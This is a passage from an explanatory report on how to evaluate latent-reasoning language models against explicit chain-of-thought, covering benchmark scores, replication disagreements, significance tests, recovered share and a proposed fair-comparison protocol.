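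GPT-4.5 scored highest of the 18 models, at about 75%. Llama 3.1 scored 65.6% with 405 billion parameters and 65.4% with 70 billion, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 21.7%. Choosing between the two languages at random would give 50%, so the lowest scores probably reflect a habit of answering in English more than an inability to reason.

That habit also weakens the main control. To check that models weren't just switching language on cue, Hagendorff and Fabi ran 800 reversed items on which replying in English was correct, and the average score was 86.5%. But a model that always replied in English would score 100% on those items without reasoning. A fairer measure would count a question as solved only if the model gets both the normal and the reversed version right. Hagendorff and Fabi acknowledge that they can't rule out shortcuts. They also left out reasoning models, which can think before they reply.

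*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports a broader test of newer models. It uses 37 benchmarks from a suite called Think Fast, most of which require an answer of a single token. The instructions told Astra to give its answer as the very first token, and the model used no hidden reasoning tokens. These are some of the results:

| Accuracy without written steps (%) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
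|---|---|---|
| GSM1k (new problems in the style of GSM8K) | 84 | 97 |
| N-hop lookup (following a chain of links) | 63 | 100 |
| Tower of London (a planning puzzle) | 37 | 70 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (a number-grid puzzle) | 3 | 15 |

Astra followed chains of up to ten links without a mistake, while the longest proofs in ProsQA have six. Astra and GPT-5.5 had different instructions, and GPT-5.5 answered each question eight times while Astra answered once, but neither difference is likely to explain gaps this large. The scores aren't enough to tell whether the gaps come from looping, better pretraining or something else.

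Leading models asked to answer immediately also differ from the no-CoT baseline used with small models, which never trains on written steps, because they have already trained on a great deal of written reasoning. They are closer to the GPT-2 trained with Coconut's curriculum but without latent steps, which did far better on ProsQA than the no-CoT model.

The same tests also give a time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when a model succeeds at it half the time. For GPT-5.5 it is about 3 minutes. Astra's is uncertain because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, leaving too few failures to fit a curve reliably. The raw fit gives 2.5 hours, but this drops to about 19 minutes if ten hypothetical benchmarks are added, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and Astra is assumed to fail them all. The post gives a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes and cites the UK AI Security Institute's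 estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone. Astra's time horizon is best treated as a rough estimate because it depends so much on invented data, and the scores on individual tests are firmer evidence.

Pause tokens did not help GPT-2 on GSM8K, but a similar kind of filler helped Astra, a large model. Its score on competition mathematics rose by 12.4 points when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 500, which carry no information about the problem. Large models can evidently use empty positions, so a latent model built on one would have to beat filler of the same length before anyone could attribute its gains to the content of its vectors.

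### Which of the four tests still separate leading models

GSM8K is no longer useful for measuring how much written or latent steps help the strongest models. Astra gets 97% on the similar GSM1k without written steps, so either kind of step could add at most three points. In September 2026, GPT-5.5 still scored 13 points below Astra on such problems without written steps, but a stronger model could score only slightly higher than Astra.

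The Think Fast suite doesn't include the other three benchmarks, so the evidence for them comes from related results. ProsQA is almost certainly too easy, because fine-tuned models with one to two billion parameters already score above 90% with either written steps or Coconut's latent steps, and Astra makes no mistakes on longer chains of links. Some CommonsenseQA questions have more than one defensible answer, so small differences near the top may only show which model agrees more often with the question writers. Blocksworld looks the most useful of the four, at least for models that answer immediately, because Astra still fails 30% of the Tower of London puzzles. Researchers can also make Blocksworld harder by adding blocks.

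Comparisons of leading models now use other tests. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, judges Astra mainly by coding, advanced mathematics and computer use. He also cites ARC-AGI-3, a set of logic puzzles meant to test generalisation, on which Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. A test can evidently go from very hard to nearly solved between one model and the next, so a benchmark for latent reasoning in large models would need difficulty that researchers can keep raising.

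## How large a gap must be and what a fair comparison holds equal

Two equally good models rarely get the same score, because a test contains only a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. A gap in scores has to be larger than this chance variation before it counts as evidence. It also has to come from the latent steps and not from another difference between the models, such as longer training.

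### The standard error of a gap

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, and the test has n questions. The standard error (SE) of its score, which is the typical size of the chance error, is:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For the gap between two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂, treating their errors as independent, it is:

SE of gap = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

If two models are equally good, chance produces a gap of two standard errors or more about one time in 20. Here is the calculation for three GPT-2 gaps from Hwang and colleagues. The latent model is Coconut on ProsQA, and on the other two tests it is the anchored sentence model, set to pass its vectors on directly.

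| Test (questions) | Latent (%) | Explicit CoT (%) | Gap | SE of gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA (500) | 97.0 | 77.5 | +19.5 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 38.3 | 43.4 | −5.1 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Blocksworld (380) | 80.8 | 84.3 | −3.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

The chance selection of questions can't explain the ProsQA gap and is unlikely to explain the GSM8K gap. The Blocksworld gap is about 13 problems, and two equally good models could easily differ by that many.

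The Blocksworld results don't show that the two models are equal. The 95% range for the gap runs from the latent model being about 9 points behind explicit CoT to 2 points ahead. Narrowing that range to 2 points either side would take about 2,800 test problems at these scores. Hwang and colleagues generate their problems with a program, so a larger test would be easy to make.

### Paired tests and repeated runs

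The formula above ignores that both models answer the same questions. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help show which model is better. McNemar's test uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to favor either one.

On Blocksworld, two models with these scores and unrelated errors would disagree on about 110 of the 380 problems. The 13-problem gap would then mean explicit CoT was right on about 61 of those and the latent model on about 48, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 25% of the time. If the models disagreed on only 25 problems, with explicit CoT right on 19 and the latent model right on 6, the gap would still be 13 problems, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1.5% of the time.

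The published scores don't show which case applies. The sentence models start from the weights of a model fine-tuned on the task, so they may well make many of the same mistakes as explicit CoT. Aswal and colleagues use McNemar's test in their experiments on ProsQA and GSM8K.

A paired test still compares only two trained models. Training the same model again with a different random seed gives another score. Hao and colleagues report 77.7% ± 21.0 points on ProntoQA for GPT-2 with pause tokens, so a single run could have made pause tokens look either useless or nearly perfect.

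The spreads that Hao and colleagues report cover only part of the margin of error. For explicit CoT on GSM8K, the spread is 0.2 points, but the standard error from having only 1,319 questions is 1.4 points. The reported spread evidently measures variation between runs and leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

Interventions on latent steps need repeated runs too. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained a four-layer model from scratch three times on their simplified version of ProsQA. Removing the latent steps lowered accuracy by 63.7 points on average, with a spread of 23.7. In one run, the model still scored 61.8% without them.

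### Recovered share

A five-point gap means more on a test where written steps add 10 points than on one where they add 50. The recovered share allows for this:

recovered share = (latent − no-CoT) / (explicit CoT − no-CoT)

It is 0% for a latent model that only matches no-CoT and 100% for one that matches explicit CoT. For Coconut in the comparison by Hwang and colleagues, it comes to:

| Test | Calculation | Recovered share | Approximate 95% range |
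|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 15.4 / 24.7 | 62% | 50% to 76% |
| CommonsenseQA | 10.7 / 12.4 | 86% | 50% to 140% |
| Blocksworld | 1.1 / 47.5 | 2% | −13% to 16% |
| ProsQA | 20.3 / 0.8 | not usable | |

The ranges account for the choice of questions in all three scores, but not for variation between training runs. The GSM8K and CommonsenseQA ranges overlap widely, so these scores don't show that Coconut recovers more on CommonsenseQA. It recovers a clearly smaller share on Blocksworld than on either of the other two.

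On ProsQA, explicit CoT beats no-CoT by only 0.8 points, or four questions. Dividing by this small gap gives a share of about 2,500%. In the replication by Dilgren and Wiegreffe, explicit CoT scored 1.8 points below no-CoT, so the share becomes about −1,200%, even though Coconut did equally well in both experiments. Their 1-billion-parameter Llama gives a more sensible share of 132%, because explicit CoT adds 7.4 points there.

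All three scores should also come from the same experiment. Hwang and colleagues appear to have copied Coconut's GSM8K score from Hao and colleagues but trained their own baselines. With Hao and colleagues' baselines, the share is 67% instead of 62%.

### How far replications disagree

Several groups have trained explicit CoT and Coconut with GPT-2. The scores below are for the test set, except in the last row.

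| Accuracy (%) | ProsQA, explicit CoT | ProsQA, Coconut | GSM8K, explicit CoT | GSM8K, Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | 77.5 | 97.0 | 42.9 | 34.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 77.7 | 96.3 | 42.0 | 34.2 |
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | 74.2 | 98.0 | 41.6 | 33.1 |
| Aswal and colleagues | 79.0 | 98.0 | 41.9 | 35.7 |
| Cui and colleagues | 81.0 | 97.8 | 43.6 | 34.1 |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (validation set) | 85.3 | 99.0 | | |

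Reported GSM8K scores agree to within three points, as do Coconut's scores on ProsQA, whereas explicit CoT scores on the ProsQA test set range from 74.2% to 81.0%. Coconut's lead on ProsQA is well established, but its size ranges from 17 to 24 points, depending on which explicit CoT score is the baseline.

The 85.3% doesn't belong in the same range, because Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained one model, chose the checkpoint that scored best on the 300 validation questions, and reported that same score. We can tell the score comes from those 300 questions because 256 out of 300 is 85.3%, while any score on 500 questions is a multiple of 0.2%.

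Replications of Coconut with the 1-billion-parameter Llama differ more on GSM8K. Wei et al. and Aswal et al. both report 33.2%, Dilgren and Wiegreffe report 35.7%, and Shen et al. report 45.3%. The lowest and highest scores are more than six standard errors apart, so the choice of questions can't explain the difference.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that Shen and colleagues used different training settings, and trust their own lower score because Hao and colleagues got only 31.7% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama. This is weak support because that larger model was probably undertrained. Coconut recovers 19% of the gain from written steps in one experiment and 47% in the other, so the disagreement changes the conclusion considerably.

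### Training data, epochs and tuning

A latent model's lead over no-CoT includes whatever the model learned from training on written reasoning traces. On ProsQA, that lead nearly disappears when a single model learns to answer both with and without latent reasoning. Extra training text can also skew a comparison unnoticed. For CommonsenseQA, Hwang and colleagues trained their semantic embeddings on web documents that the explicit CoT model never saw, and their best score, 40.3%, comes from a model anchored to those embeddings.

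The number of training epochs often differs as well. For GSM8K, Hwang and colleagues trained explicit CoT for 20 epochs. Their sentence models started from a fine-tuned model, then trained for 30 more epochs on contextual embeddings and up to 200 on predicting vectors. On ProsQA, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 for 25 epochs with explicit CoT and 50 with Coconut, but trained Llama for 10 with each. Coconut's lead fell from 23.8 points with GPT-2 to 2.4 with Llama, and some of that fall may come from equalizing the epochs instead of from the larger model.

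More training might raise the written CoT baseline. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained a written CoT model for 50 epochs and found its best checkpoint at epoch 49, so it may still have been improving. Part of its high score could therefore be real, but we can't tell how much because they used the validation set.

Papers also train Coconut on different schedules. On GSM8K with GPT-2, Hao and colleagues trained for 50 epochs in total, Zou and colleagues for 25, and Li and colleagues for 25 on written traces followed by 25 of Coconut. On CommonsenseQA, Li and colleagues trained for 10 epochs. A weak result under one schedule may not hold under the others.

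Choosing checkpoints by their test scores inflates the result. On GSM8K, Hwang and colleagues evaluated the sentence models every 10 epochs, which gives 20 checkpoints to choose from. If all 20 were equally good and their scores varied independently by about one point, the best would score nearly two points too high on average. The baselines could benefit in the same way, but they trained for 20 epochs and so probably had fewer checkpoints.

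Tuning effort is harder to measure. Hwang and colleagues tried four kinds of sentence model in two inference modes and highlighted the best, while explicit CoT had one version and the same learning rate on every test. The longer training, the choice of checkpoints and the number of variants all favour the sentence models, so the gaps by which they trail explicit CoT, 5.1 points on GSM8K and 3.5 on Blocksworld, are more likely to be too small than too large.

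The scoring rule should stay the same too. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed GPT-2's latent steps and scored the model by comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers. Accuracy stayed at 99.0%, yet they also list 17 of the 500 test questions that the model answers correctly only with its latent steps. A forced choice between two options can hide errors that the model would make when writing its own answer.

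### Sequential steps and computing cost

On GSM8K, GPT-2 with explicit CoT generates about 25 tokens in sequence, while Coconut takes about eight steps, including six latent steps and the answer. A lower score for Coconut might therefore reflect less computation rather than a weakness of reasoning with vectors.

Giving Coconut more steps doesn't automatically help, though. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports these results on grade-school arithmetic:

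| Latent steps | Accuracy (%) | Speed relative to explicit CoT |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32.7 | 3.1 times |
| 9 | 33.5 | 2.5 times |
| 12 | 31.3 | 2.1 times |
| 15 | 32.4 | 1.8 times |
| 21 | 32.7 | 1.4 times |

With more latent steps, most of the speed advantage disappears and accuracy hardly changes. But the longer versions add as many as seven latent steps at each stage of the curriculum, and Hao and colleagues found training unstable with three. The experiment shows that extra steps don't help under this curriculum, though they might under a gentler one.

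Comparisons of efficiency also depend on whether one counts tokens or measures time. Hao and colleagues report both for GPT-2, including latent steps in the token counts and timing one question at a time on an A100 GPU.

| | GSM8K, tokens | GSM8K, seconds | ProsQA, tokens | ProsQA, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-CoT | 2.2 | 0.03 | 8.2 | 0.08 |
| Coconut | 8.2 | 0.09 | 14.2 | 0.15 |
| Explicit CoT | 25.0 | 0.26 | 49.4 | 0.47 |

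Here time follows the token count closely, but this breaks down when a model computes its latent positions in parallel, as LOTUS does.

The saving is smaller in arithmetic operations. Hwang and colleagues measured these for their anchored sentence model:

| Billion operations per question | CommonsenseQA | ProsQA | GSM8K | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit CoT | 25.9 | 101.0 | 21.5 | 58.7 |
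| Sentence model, decoder decides when to stop | 10.0 | 70.2 | 12.7 | 28.6 |
| Sentence model, small classifier decides | 8.5 | 64.0 | 10.8 | 26.7 |

On ProsQA, the sentence model with the decoder saves only about 30%, because both models must first read a question of about 357 tokens. Reading takes many operations but little time, since the processor handles all the tokens in parallel.

It isn't enough for a latent-reasoning model to use less computation than explicit CoT if another model does just as well with even less. On ProsQA, GPT-2 trained on Coconut's curriculum without latent steps scores 95.5% and writes 8.2 tokens, the same number as no-CoT. It should therefore take about 0.08 seconds, roughly half of Coconut's time, and its accuracy is only 1.5 points lower.

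### Stopping rules

When a model writes its reasoning, its own output determines when it answers. Latent models need another stopping rule. Hao and colleagues fix the number of steps, while the sentence models stop when the decoder's first token marks an answer. Hwang and colleagues call this second rule an oracle, which is a little misleading because it doesn't use the correct answer. The rule adds a decoder pass at every step.

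The small classifier takes less compute and looks almost as good, with 98.0% accuracy on Blocksworld and over 99% on the other tests. But after every step it has to decide whether to stop. If the 98.0% applies to each decision and errors are independent, it would get all ten decisions right in about 82% of nine-move plans. Stopping at the wrong step matters especially on Blocksworld, where the answer is the number of moves.

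Hwang and colleagues report the number of operations with the classifier, 26.7 billion, but not the accuracy with it. The 80.8% accuracy on Blocksworld therefore belongs with the 28.6 billion operations used without the classifier. A fair comparison would take both numbers from the same system.

### A minimal protocol

**Baselines.** Researchers would train five models from the same base model, on the same questions:

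1. no-CoT
2. explicit CoT
3. the latent model
4. the latent model's curriculum with nothing in place of the latent steps
5. the same curriculum with as many blank tokens as there are latent steps

The last four would use identical traces. The main comparison would be between the third and fourth models, because it isolates the latent steps. The fifth would show whether those steps do more than blank positions, and the first two are needed to calculate the recovered share. Each model would get the same number of epochs and the same number of trial settings, and its final settings and checkpoint would be chosen using only the validation set.

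**Intervention.** Researchers would replace each latent vector with the average vector for its position, calculated from training questions, and measure the change in accuracy. They would also substitute vectors from a question with a different answer and check whether the model's answer changes to match that question's answer.

Random noise of a realistic size makes a useful control. Aswal and colleagues added noise no larger than the vectors' ordinary variation from one step to the next, and their GPT-2 models kept their accuracy on both ProsQA and GSM8K. If averaging the vectors lowers accuracy and noise of the same size doesn't, the loss comes from the information that averaging removes.

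The difficulty sweep would start with problems that the fourth model can solve and make them harder until that model does no better than guessing. ProsQA problems would get longer proofs, with chains of equal length and the same number of incoming links for both answer options. Blocksworld problems would require more moves and then include more blocks, and Countdown problems could use more numbers. GSM8K questions can be grouped by the number of steps in their traces. CommonsenseQA has no comparable way to vary difficulty, which limits what it can contribute.

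If latent steps carry out part of the reasoning, the third model's lead over the fourth should grow as problems get longer, at least until the third model fails too. A constant lead would suggest a general benefit from training. Explicit CoT has to score well above guessing at every length, or the problems may be too hard for the base model.

A fair comparison would use at least 1,000 test questions at each level of difficulty, which keeps the standard error of a gap below about 2.3 percentage points even without pairing the two methods' results by question. Researchers would train every model with at least three random seeds, and preferably five. This is practical even for larger models. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight GPUs in about one hour with Coconut and four with written steps, so five runs of each would take about 25 hours.

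McNemar's test can compare individual pairs of models. For the overall gap, researchers would use a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing questions and training runs at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the gap each time. The middle 95% of the results gives a range that accounts for chance variation in both questions and training runs. Aswal and colleagues use 1,000 draws but resample only the questions. They also adjust for the number of tests, because about one in 20 comparisons between equally accurate models would otherwise look significant by luck.

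To claim that a latent model matches explicit CoT, researchers would set a margin in advance, such as two points, and show that the 95% confidence interval for the gap lies within it. They would publish every model's answer to every question so that others could rerun the paired tests without training anything. They would also report the number of sequential steps, arithmetic operations and time per question at a stated batch size.
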